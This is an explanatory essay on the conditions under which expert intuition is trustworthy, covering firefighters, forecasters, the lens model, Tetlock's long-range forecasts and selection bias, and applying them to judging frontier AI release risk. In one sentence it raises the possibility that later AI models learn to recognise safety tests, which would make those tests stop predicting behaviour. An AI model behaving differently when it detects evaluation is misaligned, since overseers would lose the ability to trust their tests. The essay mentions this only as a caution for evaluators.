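# When expert intuition can be trusted, and whether judgements about frontier AI risk qualify

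## What expert intuition is and the two conditions for trusting it

Expert intuition is a judgement that comes to mind from experience, without the expert working through explicit steps. A chess master sees a strong move at a glance, and a doctor suspects the right disease as the patient walks in. Psychologists argued for decades over how far to trust such judgements, partly because the two main groups of researchers studied different experts. They now largely agree that it depends on the kind of work the expert does and how the expert learned it, and very little on how sure the expert feels.

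That finding is useful to anyone who must act on an expert's word. Suppose a company's specialists say its new AI model is safe enough to release. Their tests settle some questions, but no set of tests covers everything a model might do once large numbers of people use it, so the verdict also depends a good deal on judgement. A board member, regulator or minister then has to decide how far to trust the verdict, usually without being able to redo the work. The same difficulty arises when equally qualified specialists say the danger is high.

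Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The gravest risk is an AI catastrophe, in which AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. No such event has occurred, so no expert has correctly predicted one or missed one.

Experts who want to be precise give probabilities instead of vague words like "low" and "high". Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Weather forecasters are the usual example. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), a review of the research, reports that when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Most people do much worse, and are typically right about 70% of the time when they feel 90% sure. Calibration can only be measured over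 many forecasts, so one estimate of an event that can happen only once can't show whether the forecaster is well calibrated.

### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, who studied how chess masters think, wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings back information stored in the expert's memory, and that information contains the answer. A small child who tells a dog from a cat does the same thing, and cannot explain how either. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein adopted Simon's definition as common ground in their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, although Kahneman had spent his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong and Klein had spent his on experts whose intuition served them well.

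The early evidence on expert intuition came from chess. Masters who glance at a board from a real game can rebuild it from memory far better than novices can, but as Larrick and Feiler recount, the advantage disappears when the experimenter places the pieces at random. Masters have a store of familiar positions, between 50,000 and 100,000 by one estimate, rather than better memories in general.

Klein found something similar among firefighters, who have much less time to think. In 1985 he and his colleagues interviewed 26 officers, who had 23 years of experience on average, about fires and rescues that had tested them. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) divided the 32 incidents into 156 decision points, where the commander could have taken more than one course of action. At 127 of these points, the officers recognised a familiar kind of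 situation and knew what to do about it. They compared options at only 18, although the researchers had expected them to weigh two options against each other. The officers seldom felt that they had decided anything.

Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. The commander sizes up the fire and one plausible course of action comes to mind. The commander then imagines carrying it out, to see whether it would work in this building with this crew. If it would, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander changes it or, if no easy change would fix it, drops it and tests the next most plausible option in the same way. So even in this prominent example of expert intuition, the commander deliberately checks what intuition suggests.

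One of the officers had led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back and turned a hose on it. The water did not have the effect he expected, and the house was growing intensely hot but was very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he noticed, before he could say what was wrong, that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit the pattern of fires he knew.

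The researchers studied how commanders decide. They came across some errors of judgement but did not score whether the decisions were right. They also relied on the officers' memories and often had to infer what the other options had been. In one incident, long experience of ordinary fires had not made the local officers experts in the fire they faced, which burned at an oil pumping station for almost a week and was unlike anything they had dealt with. They matched the situation to something familiar at 10 of the 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in all the other incidents. They discussed the choices in groups, sometimes for hours, and eventually brought in consultants.

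Nurses in neonatal intensive care provide better evidence of accuracy, because a laboratory result later showed whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein describe research by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter on nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew, but the researchers drew out a set of signs by taking them back through particular cases one at a time. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, which became the basis of a training programme. Kahneman and Klein do not report how many infants the nurses wrongly suspected of having an infection, so their account does not establish how accurate the nurses were overall. It does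 show that careful questioning can turn a feeling into a list of signs that other people can check. A regulator who hears that an engineer "has a good sense" of a model could reasonably ask for the same exercise.

### Conviction without skill

Kahneman's view of experts began with a failure of his own. As a young man in the Israeli army's psychology branch, he helped assess candidates for officer training. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes one of the tests. Eight soldiers who did not know each other, without insignia of rank, had to get themselves and a long log over a wall about six feet high. If the log touched the ground or the wall, or any of the men touched the wall, they had to start again. Kahneman and a colleague noted who took charge, who sulked when the group rejected his idea and who gave up. They felt that they were seeing each man's true nature,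 so they predicted with confidence that one man would be a star and another would never make it.

Every few months the assessors learned how their predictions compared with the opinions of the commanders at the officer-training school. The predictions were little better than blind guesses. This depressed the assessors for a while, but when the next candidates arrived and picked up the log, the assessors felt they could see each man's character as clearly as before. The statistics didn't change how they judged the new candidates and barely changed how confident they felt. Kahneman coined the term "illusion of validity" for this.

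The assessors did get clear enough feedback, though it came late and as statistics about groups of candidates. But watching men handle a log for an hour revealed hardly anything about how they would lead in training or in combat, so there was little the assessors could learn from feedback. Kahneman thinks they had answered an easier question, who led well at the wall, and mistaken it for an answer to the harder one. Anyone who watches an AI model briefly under artificial conditions and then predicts how it will behave in the world runs a similar risk. The size of that risk depends on the particular tests and on whether anyone has compared their results with later behaviour.

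### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, and gave their joint paper the subtitle "A Failure to Disagree". They conclude that skilled intuition can develop only when two conditions are met.

First, the expert must work in a valid environment. Kahneman and Klein define high validity as "stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and subsequent events", or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions. The cues must exist, even if the expert can't name them. A building about to collapse very probably gives early signs, and so does an infant with an infection. Public information doesn't give such signs of a share's future price, because buyers and sellers would already have acted on them and moved the price. Kahneman once took eight years of results for some 25 wealth advisers at one firm and correlated their rankings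 for every pair of years. If some advisers were more skilled than others, the same ones should have ranked near the top year after year, but the average correlation was 0.01.

An environment can have high validity even when outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment, despite the role of chance, because good players learn to recognise favourable bets and win more over time. So an expert who says "I could be wrong about this model" has not shown that the validity condition fails. It would fail if the observable features of models had no stable connection with the harm in question.

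The other condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the environment, which Kahneman and Klein describe as prolonged practice and feedback "that is both rapid and unequivocal". How much practice depends on the skill. Chess masters may need 10,000 hours, while a child learns to tell dogs from cats after seeing a modest number of each. Experience does not help people who learn false lessons from it, as happens in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls wicked environments. Experience with usual cases also may not prepare someone for an unusual one. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding on its structural supports. The physics of fire is the same there as anywhere else, but the crew has had no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

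Both conditions are necessary. When both hold, Kahneman and Klein expect people with enough talent to develop skill eventually. The distinction matters in practice because an organisation can improve poor feedback by keeping records or running simulations, but practice cannot teach anyone to read signs that do not exist.

Experts cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition is correct because, in Kahneman and Klein's words, there is "no subjective marker" that separates correct intuitions from those that come from crude mental shortcuts. A well-known puzzle shows that a wrong answer can come to mind as easily as a right one. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone immediately thinks that the ball costs 10 cents. Simple arithmetic shows that it costs 5, but about half of the students at universities such as MIT and Princeton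 gave the wrong answer, as did around 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

On this account, confidence mostly reflects how consistent the available information is. Information can be consistent because it is good, or because there is little of it and it is repetitive. Ten safety tests that all measure much the same thing may make a team more confident than three tests that measure different things, even though they justify less confidence.

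The experts Klein studied, though, seemed less prone to overconfidence, and he and Kahneman agree that weather forecasters and engineers typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. Both professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. So experts' sense of their own limits may deserve some weight, but mainly in fields that already largely meet the two conditions, and it is poor evidence that a field meets them.

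After their joint paper, Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about the kind of decision that an AI company faces. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that nobody should simply act on a gut feeling, but that people should treat it as important data and evaluate it deliberately. He thought that big strategic decisions in business, though not high-validity, have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was warier of intuition wherever a problem is unique or nearly so, and worried that executives would miss entire aspects of it, such as what a competitor was about to do. Releasing a model more capable than any before it looks more like those strategic decisions than like fighting a house fire. Klein would listen to the developers' hunches about the release and then test them. Kahneman would give those hunches less weight from the start, which is the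 safer approach to risks without precedent.

### Which professions have it, and for which tasks

The psychologist James Shanteau had already argued, in *Competence in experts* (1992), that researchers disagreed so sharply because they had been studying different domains. Decision researchers, who thought poorly of experts, had mainly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists, who admired experts, had mainly studied expertise in stable subjects, such as physics. His review sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed, and Kahneman and Klein report the result as follows.

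| Performance in Shanteau's review | Professions |
|---|---|
| Real expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance despite experience | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
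| On both lists | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau looked for an explanation of the split in the work itself. Education and standing do not explain it, since psychiatrists and court judges have plenty of both and grain inspectors outperform them. His list of features, much like Kahneman and Klein's, included predictable outcomes, enough experience and good feedback. He added that experts do better when the thing they judge stays the same. A soil sample does not change while an expert examines it, whereas a job applicant's later performance depends heavily on events that have not happened yet. By that standard, experts are likely to do worse at judging a technology that changes from one model to the next. The lists of professions are more than thirty years old, however, and cover only the tasks that researchers happened to study, so they cannot show how well, say, an intelligence analyst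 does every part of the job.

The three professions on both lists show why such a verdict would be a mistake. Nurses, physicians and auditors have real skill in some of their tasks and little or none in others. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in professional life. An auditor may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail.

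Larrick and Feiler explain the clearest case, which comes from finance. An analyst can estimate what a company is worth, because earnings, growth and competition are informative about value. Predicting whether the share price will rise is much harder, because competing analysts have made the same estimates and traded on them. The price already reflects what they know, and its further movement is close to random. Analysts answer both questions with the same knowledge, vocabulary and air of authority. Kahneman and Klein note that both professionals and those who watch them find it hard to tell where the expertise stops. An AI engineer who can reliably predict whether a training run will succeed would need separate evidence of skill at judging whether the resulting model could help to cause a catastrophe.

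### The order of the checks

Someone who has to weigh the developer's assurance can take the checks in the following order.

1. Ask whether the domain has patterns that anyone could learn. If it has none, the expert's years of experience count for nothing on this question.
2. If it has, ask what feedback the expert has received, how soon, and whether it could have taught the wrong lesson.
3. Compare the expert's past confidence with the expert's past accuracy, where a record exists.
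4. Split "the risk" into the separate judgements inside it, and put each one through the first three checks, since an expert may pass on some and fail on others.
5. Look at how earlier forecasts about AI turned out. They are the nearest thing to a track record in this field.
6. For catastrophe, where there are no outcomes to score, find out whether experts agree with one another and whether the same person gives the same estimate when the question changes form. Agreement and stability do not prove accuracy, but their absence counts against an estimate.
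7. Ask whether anyone could be calibrated about an event that has never happened, and what would count as evidence of it.
8. Decide how to use a judgement that has failed. Failure gives no licence to assume the opposite: if experts have no demonstrated skill in judging a risk to be low, that does not make the risk high.

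## Checking whether the domain has patterns an expert could learn

A task has validity if the things an expert can observe beforehand have a stable connection with what happens afterwards. Validity doesn't depend on who performs the task, so we check it before looking at the expert's record.

The connection between cues and outcomes can be loose. Poker players and people who predict share prices are both often wrong, but only the poker players can be wrong less often by making better use of the cues.

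A small change in what experts are asked to judge can change whether there are patterns they could learn, as with the analyst who can value a company but can't predict its share price. Larrick and Feiler describe the same difference for scouts who assess college players for teams in America's National Football League. The players whom scouts rate highly tend to have better professional careers, and any team's staff would choose better than a group of novices. But no team reliably chooses better than its rivals, because they have all invested heavily in scouting. A scout who claims to recognise a good player is therefore probably right, but has much less reason to claim to spot good players whom the other teams have missed.

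### How predictability limits accuracy

Psychologists can measure how much a weak domain limits an expert's accuracy with a method based on Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person sees an outcome only indirectly, through a set of cues. For example, a doctor might estimate how long patients will stay in hospital from their age, symptoms and test results. A researcher collects many of these estimates, along with the actual lengths of stay, and fits two linear equations to the cues, one to predict the actual stay and the other to predict the doctor's estimate. Each equation gives every cue a fixed weight and adds up the results.

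An equation that dates from 1964 then breaks the doctor's accuracy into parts:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Every term is a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, define them as follows:

- **r** is accuracy, the correlation between the person's judgements and the actual outcomes.
- **Re** is the predictability of the environment: how closely the best linear combination of the cues matches the outcomes.
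- **Rs** is consistency: how closely the person's judgements match the linear equation fitted to them. It falls when the person weighs the same cues differently from one case to the next.
- **G** is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two equations. It is high when the person gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the person picks up something real that the equations miss, such as a cue that nobody recorded.

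Suppose an expert weighs the cues well (G = 0.9), is fairly consistent (Rs = 0.8) and picks up nothing beyond the recorded cues (C = 0). The second half of the equation is then zero, and accuracy is G × Re × Rs. In a domain where Re is 0.9, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. In a domain where Re is 0.3, the same expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.22. The share of the variation in outcomes that the judgements account for falls from about 42% to about 5%. Someone who used the recorded cues perfectly in the second domain would still reach an accuracy of only 0.3.

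The equation's C term measures part of the feel for a case that comes with experience. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.17 in studies of experts and 0.03 in studies of novices. If the expert in the example had a C of 0.17, accuracy would rise from 0.22 to 0.31 in the weak domain and from 0.65 to 0.69 in the predictable one, so it would still be much lower in the weak domain. Experience could matter more than this if researchers recorded the wrong cues. A low Re shows only that the recorded cues predict poorly in a linear equation, and better cues may exist.

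In a 2007 analysis, Karelaia and Hogarth gathered results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) In the 2007 analysis, accuracy averaged 0.55 and consistency 0.80. Replacing each person with a linear equation fitted to that person's own judgements would have raised average accuracy to 0.64, because the equation applies the same weights every time.

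Kahneman and Klein describe an early study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements and tried it on new cases. The equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they modelled.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that predictability explained little of the difference in accuracy between tasks, and that how people used the cues mattered more. This is weak evidence against the importance of the domain, because predictability averaged 0.79 and most of the tasks came from laboratories, where experimenters usually supplied two or three cues. We can't learn from such tasks how people cope with a domain that has hardly any patterns. In the field studies, people also tended to be less consistent where the environment was less predictable. If that holds generally,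 the figure of 0.22 is too high, because the expert's consistency would fall along with Re.

The averages are only rough. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier analyses of this kind did not properly correct for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies. This criticism does not affect the worked example, because the lens equation is algebra and does not depend on the averages.

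### When a formula beats the expert

Much of the evidence against expert judgement comes from studies comparing professionals with statistical formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 such studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. The tasks included predicting suicide attempts, the length of psychiatric hospital stays and college performance. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formula did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

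Kahneman and Klein think the studies mainly show that the professionals worked in poor environments, not that they were foolish. The formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the professionals, and the studies produced no clear case of a professional overlooking a highly reliable cue that the formula used. People usually find strong, simple cues if they get enough experience and prompt, accurate feedback. When the cues are weak, statistical analysis is better at detecting them, and a formula uses them consistently.

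This is largely convincing, but it slightly understates how much the professionals are at fault. Inconsistency is a failing of the person, and the lens equation shows that it reduces accuracy more where the domain is predictable. Perfect consistency would raise the accuracy of the expert in the worked example from 0.65 to 0.81 in the predictable domain, but only from 0.22 to 0.27 in the weak one, so a formula's forecasts there would still be poor.

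A formula, too, would do no better than chance on new cases if the cues had no connection with the outcome. So the domains where formulas beat experts had weak validity rather than none. A company that finds that a simple formula outperforms its experts has learned that its cues carry information its experts are not fully using.

Building such a formula requires many similar cases, a reliable way to measure the outcome, and conditions stable enough that the formula will not soon become obsolete. Bank loans meet these requirements, and formulas have largely replaced loan officers. Rare or new events provide too few cases to calculate Re, so the argument for validity has to rest on knowledge of how the outcome comes about. Political forecasters are often in this position, and researchers have argued for decades about how well they do.

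### Forecasting politics decades ahead

Kahneman and Klein judged that long-term political forecasts, like predictions of share prices, have close to zero validity. They relied on *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the late twentieth century, Tetlock asked specialists for the probabilities of political and economic events inside and outside their own fields, and checked most of the answers one, three or five years later. Specialists struggled to beat either people from other fields or a simple rule that leaders, policies and economic indicators would keep changing at their usual rates.

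Kahneman and Klein took such consistent failure by highly educated people as a sign that the task itself was impossible. They ask readers to suppose that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been conceived as girls. History would almost certainly have taken another course, but no one can work out which.

Tetlock draws a narrower conclusion from his own data. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out that the 2005 study did not show that experts do as badly as chance. It also did not show that forecasting beyond five years is futile, because it had no data directly on that question. Moreover, experts can tie with newspaper readers either because neither group knows anything useful or because both know what matters, so a tie does not show that outcomes are unpredictable. For example, an arms-control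 specialist and a newspaper reader can both predict that Norway will not build nuclear weapons. The specialist's extra knowledge adds little there, even though the outcome is predictable.

Better evidence of predictability came from forecasting tournaments that a research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, most of them less than a year away. Some generalists, whom Tetlock's team named superforecasters, stayed well ahead of the rest from one year to the next. Luck would not keep producing the same winners, so these events must have had patterns that a skilled person could use. The tournaments could not show whether events decades away are predictable. Research from this period also encouraged the beliefs that specialists can hardly beat well-informed generalists and that everyone's accuracy falls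 as forecasts reach further ahead.

The long-range study tested both beliefs. In 1988 and 1997, alongside his main project, Tetlock asked forecasters to look 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last of these forecasts came due in 2022. The study covers which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run, both of which change slowly. For the nuclear question, forecasters estimated how likely each country was to declare officially that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. The researchers counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant subject and saw the topic as central to their professional identity.

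In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators on the study, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) measured how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not. The score is the probability that the forecasts rated a randomly chosen country that acquired nuclear weapons as likelier to do so than a randomly chosen country that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

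| Subject and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

Forecasts in a zero-validity environment would score about 0.5, and even the 25-year forecasts of border changes did much better than that. On nuclear weapons, the specialists lost hardly any accuracy over the longer period, and their lead over the generalists grew. A government that acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the cases in which a country acquired weapons, with false alarms in 4% of the cases in which a country did not. On borders, specialists had no consistent advantage, and both groups' accuracy fell faster.

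The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, attributes the difference to how regular the causes are. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs money, technology and leaders who think the weapons are worth the sanctions, and a specialist can check those requirements for any country. But borders change for reasons that vary from place to place, so a scholar of separatism in Sri Lanka has little advantage in judging Canada. Treisman thinks expertise helps most when causes are moderately regular, because everyone forecasts correctly when they are very regular and nobody does when they are very irregular.

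Another commentator, Etel Solingen, suggests that generalists relied too much on a popular theory that threatened states will arm themselves, while specialists also considered domestic politics and international pressure. The average 25-year forecasts fit her suggestion fairly well. Generalists gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons and Iraq 49%, compared with the specialists' 6% and 37%. For Pakistan, which did acquire them, the generalists' forecast was 51% and the specialists' was 71%.

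These results rest on very few events. The averages cover 23 countries, of which only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and India and Pakistan carried out their tests within weeks of each other in 1998. The specialists were also wrong about Iran, which they gave a 52% chance of acquiring the bomb. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired it, but would soon have vanished if Arab countries had then followed.

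The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses, including small samples, a crude measure of expertise and forecasters who had little time to think. They accept that the specialists' success could be a fluke, since comparing specialists with generalists on enough topics will eventually produce one where the specialists win. They also picked subjects on which long-range forecasters had a reasonable chance of success. Treisman's explanation is plausible, but he offered it after the results were known, and it needs testing on new forecasts.

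The scores also don't measure whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Forecasters who ranked every country correctly but made every probability five times too high would still get a perfect score. That matters to a minister who needs to know whether a risk is 1% or 5%.

Even with these reservations, the study is enough to reject the claim that all long-range political forecasting has almost no validity, but it does not show that all such forecasting is valid. "Politics" is too broad to check as a single domain. So is "AI risk", which includes some judgements that have stable cues and others that may have none.

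### Running the check

Someone who has to rely on an expert can run the check without knowing the field well, by asking a few questions and being persistent.

The first step is to ask what the expert is predicting and which cues the prediction depends on. The outcome has to be clear enough that everyone can later agree whether it happened. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a vague forecast can be impossible to score. "A declared nuclear power with a verified test" is clear enough, unlike "a growing nuclear threat". The cues should be things that another person could observe before the event. Experts sometimes have trouble listing them, as the nurses in neonatal intensive care did, and may need to talk through particular cases first. If no cues emerge even then, they may still exist, but nobody has given a reason to think so.

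Listing the cues an expert relies on is useful even when the expert turns out to be right, because a good list can help train the expert's successors. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people learned judgement tasks best when they were told how the cues related to the outcomes.

The next question is why the cues should stay linked to the outcome. A long record of similar cases is a good answer if conditions have not changed much. Where no such record exists, the expert should be able to describe a mechanism. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of structural engineers, who can't say when a particular house will slide down a hill but can explain how the risk depends on the slope, soil type, foundation depth and storm severity. If an expert has neither a record nor a mechanism, the listener should treat the judgement as an impression.

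The next step is to ask what could make the cues stop predicting outcomes. People may change their behaviour once they know which cues others are watching, as investors do. The new case may also lie outside the range of the old ones. A specialist who judges nuclear ambitions by a country's enrichment plants would get no warning if an ally gave that country a finished bomb. A safety test that predicts how today's AI models behave could stop doing so if later models learned to recognise the test. An expert who has thought about the matter can usually name several such possibilities and say how anyone would notice them, so an expert who insists there are none probably hasn't looked for them.

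The most common mistake is to skip these questions and judge the domain by the seniority of the person speaking. For example, a board might ask whether anyone can forecast a certain kind of failure and be told that the chief scientist has thirty years' experience. That is plenty of time to learn any patterns that exist, but it doesn't show that there are any. The chief scientist may also have earned the position through different work, such as designing systems or running a laboratory. A junior engineer's judgement can deserve more trust than a famous scientist's if the engineer has strong cues to work from and the scientist has none.

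In the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth analysed, experts were no more accurate overall than novices. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the tasks, experts were more consistent but no better at weighting the cues correctly. Consistency may be easy to mistake for expertise because a person who gives steady, well-organised answers sounds knowledgeable. Larrick and Feiler point out that an astrologer can reason consistently, and even eloquently, about how the stars affect human behaviour. In the lens equation, an astrologer's Rs could be close to 1, but Re would still be zero.

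## Checking what feedback the expert has had

Even in a domain full of patterns, experts can't learn from their judgements if they never find out which were right. The amount of outcome feedback, meaning information about what happened after a judgement, varies even within one profession. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman compares anaesthetists with radiologists. An anaesthetist who misjudges a dose usually sees the effect within minutes, but a radiologist who misses a tumour may never hear about it, because the patient goes back to another doctor. A radiologist can therefore have as many years of experience as an anaesthetist but far fewer chances to learn from mistakes.

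### Kind and wicked environments

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), Robin Hogarth called learning environments "kind" or "wicked" depending on their feedback. In a kind environment, feedback is prompt, accurate and representative of the cases the expert will judge later. In a wicked one, it is missing, delayed, selective or misleading, so people can learn the wrong lesson from experience. Hogarth's example of someone in a kind environment, quoted in Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), is a meteorologist. She knows how weather systems develop and has current data to work from. She can then check her forecast against the weather, which the forecast does not affect.

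His best-known example of a wicked environment comes from the memoirs of the physician Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a doctor in New York was famous for recognising typhoid before anyone else could see signs of it. He thought he could detect the disease by feeling patients' tongues, and he went from one patient to the next without washing his hands. The patients he picked out repeatedly fell ill a week or two later because he was giving them typhoid.

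The doctor would have passed a careless check of his feedback. He saw many cases, and clear results within weeks showed that his predictions were right. This feedback misled him because his examination caused the illness he was predicting. A colleague could have discovered this by looking at similar patients the doctor had never touched.

Acting on a good judgement can also make it look bad. Suppose an engineer warns that a part will fail and the company replaces it. The part never fails, and some colleagues decide the engineer is an alarmist. They can't tell whether the warning was right unless somebody tests the old part. When a judgement affects what happens next, the expert's record, good or bad, means little until someone works out what would have happened otherwise.

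### Learning in one setting and judging in another

Hogarth later made the idea more exact with Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer, in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (2015). People acquire information in one setting and use it to predict or choose in another. As the software engineer Marc Brooker explains in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, the three psychologists call the information in the learning setting L and the information that matters in the target setting T. The environment is kind if L and T match closely, as they do for someone who has forecast the weather in one city for ten years and now has to forecast it for next week.

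In a wicked environment, the situations an expert learns from may cover only part of the situations they have to judge. Brooker's example is the Chernobyl nuclear power station, whose reactor had design faults its operators did not know about. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test that ended in the 1986 explosion, later asked how operators could have compensated for such faults. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but operators could not have learned about a fault from years of normal operation that never exposed it.

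L may also include cases that no longer apply. The physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* describes a safety officer who studied almost 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. But these included the first few flights of new designs, when engineers were still finding and fixing mistakes. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, so anyone who applied the rate from all the flights to a mature rocket would expect twice as many failures as he did.

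L and T often overlap only partly. Suppose a doctor trains in a city hospital and then takes over a village surgery. Broken bones look the same in both places. But most of the hospital's headache patients came because another doctor was already worried about them, while most headaches in the village are harmless. The doctor will probably suspect brain tumours too often, and may be slow to recognise minor illnesses that never reached the hospital.

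L and T can even have nothing relevant in common. If a flight simulator gets the physics of ice on the wings wrong, pilots who have practised for icy conditions only in that simulator have learned nothing that will help them in the air. They may be worse off than pilots who know they have had no practice.

For an AI developer, pre-release tests are the learning setting and public use of the model is the target setting. How closely the two match depends on what the developer is judging. Tests of whether a model can write working code can closely resemble how programmers will use it. Tests of whether anyone can misuse the model will miss any method the testers did not think of. Brooker points out that in security, an attacker is actively trying to make the environment wicked.

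Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer conclude that errors in a kind environment, where the setting in which people learn matches the one in which they make judgements, must be the person's fault. That goes slightly too far, since a sound forecast can turn out wrong through bad luck in any environment, but their distinction still helps in deciding what to fix. A more careful expert would do better when the settings match, but when they don't, replacing the expert with a more careful one who has had the same experience may change very little.

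### How selection hides mistakes

Hogarth had described one common mismatch in a 1978 paper with Hillel Einhorn on why people stay confident in poor judgement. Part of their answer is that people who select others, such as employers and admissions officers, see how those they accept turn out but rarely see what becomes of those they reject. The people they accept also get training, money or encouragement, which helps them succeed whether or not they were a good choice.

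Suppose a selector has 200 applicants for a training programme and chooses 100 of them by tossing a coin. Among both the 100 chosen and the 100 rejected, 60 people would succeed without help. The programme enables half of the other 40 people who take it to succeed.

| | 100 accepted | 100 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed without help | 60 | 60 |
| Would succeed only with help | 20 | 20 |
| Would fail either way | 20 | 20 |
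| What the selector sees | 80 successes, 20 failures | Nothing |

The selector has no skill, yet four out of five choices turn out well. The selector would not learn from experience that the rejected applicants were just as good.

The success rate can even rank two selectors in the wrong order. A second selector might have much weaker applicants, only 20% of whom would succeed without help. Suppose this selector is very good and picks 100 people, 50 of whom would succeed unaided. If the programme helps half of the other 50 to succeed, the total is 75. An employer who compared the two records would promote the selector who tossed a coin, because that selector's success rate is higher.

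To measure a selector's skill, someone has to find out how the rejected applicants did elsewhere, or accept a few of them at random and see how they do. A bank can afford to make some small loans to customers it would normally refuse, but a regulator can't approve a few drugs it believes are deadly, so some selectors will never get this feedback.

A reviewer who decides whether AI models are fit for release has the same problem. The developer monitors approved models and repairs faults as users find them, which prevents some of the harm that a bad approval would have caused. Blocked models never reach the public, so they do no harm whether they were dangerous or safe. A very cautious reviewer is therefore no better informed than a lax one, and can block too many models for years without finding out.

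### What a clean record proves

When disasters are rare, a spotless record is weak evidence of a reviewer's skill, because a reviewer who approved everything could easily have one too. Suppose such a reviewer has approved 30 releases, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster. The chance that all 30 go well is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so about seven in ten such reviewers would have spotless records.

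The same calculation for other levels of risk shows how little 30 clean releases can distinguish.

| Chance of disaster per release | Chance that all 30 releases are clean |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

Thirty releases without a disaster do count against the highest risks. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 9.5%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the chance of disaster per release was below about 9.5%. Dividing three by the number of releases without a disaster gives a quick approximation, here 10%.

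An upper limit of 9.5% on the chance of disaster is weak assurance, because few boards would release anything with a risk that high. Getting the limit below 1% would take 299 clean releases, and getting it below 0.1% would take almost 3,000. If a board began by assuming that the rate was either 1% or 0.1%, with equal probability, then after 30 clean releases it should think the lower rate only 57% likely.

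Even these figures hold only if every release carries the same risk, which is doubtful for AI because developers keep releasing more capable models. Thirty clean releases of weaker models may be poor evidence about the next one. Some harms might also take years to appear, so some releases counted as clean might later prove harmful. The reviewer may still be skilled, but an excellent reviewer and a useless one could easily have the same record, so a listener needs some other way to tell them apart.

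### The Space Shuttle

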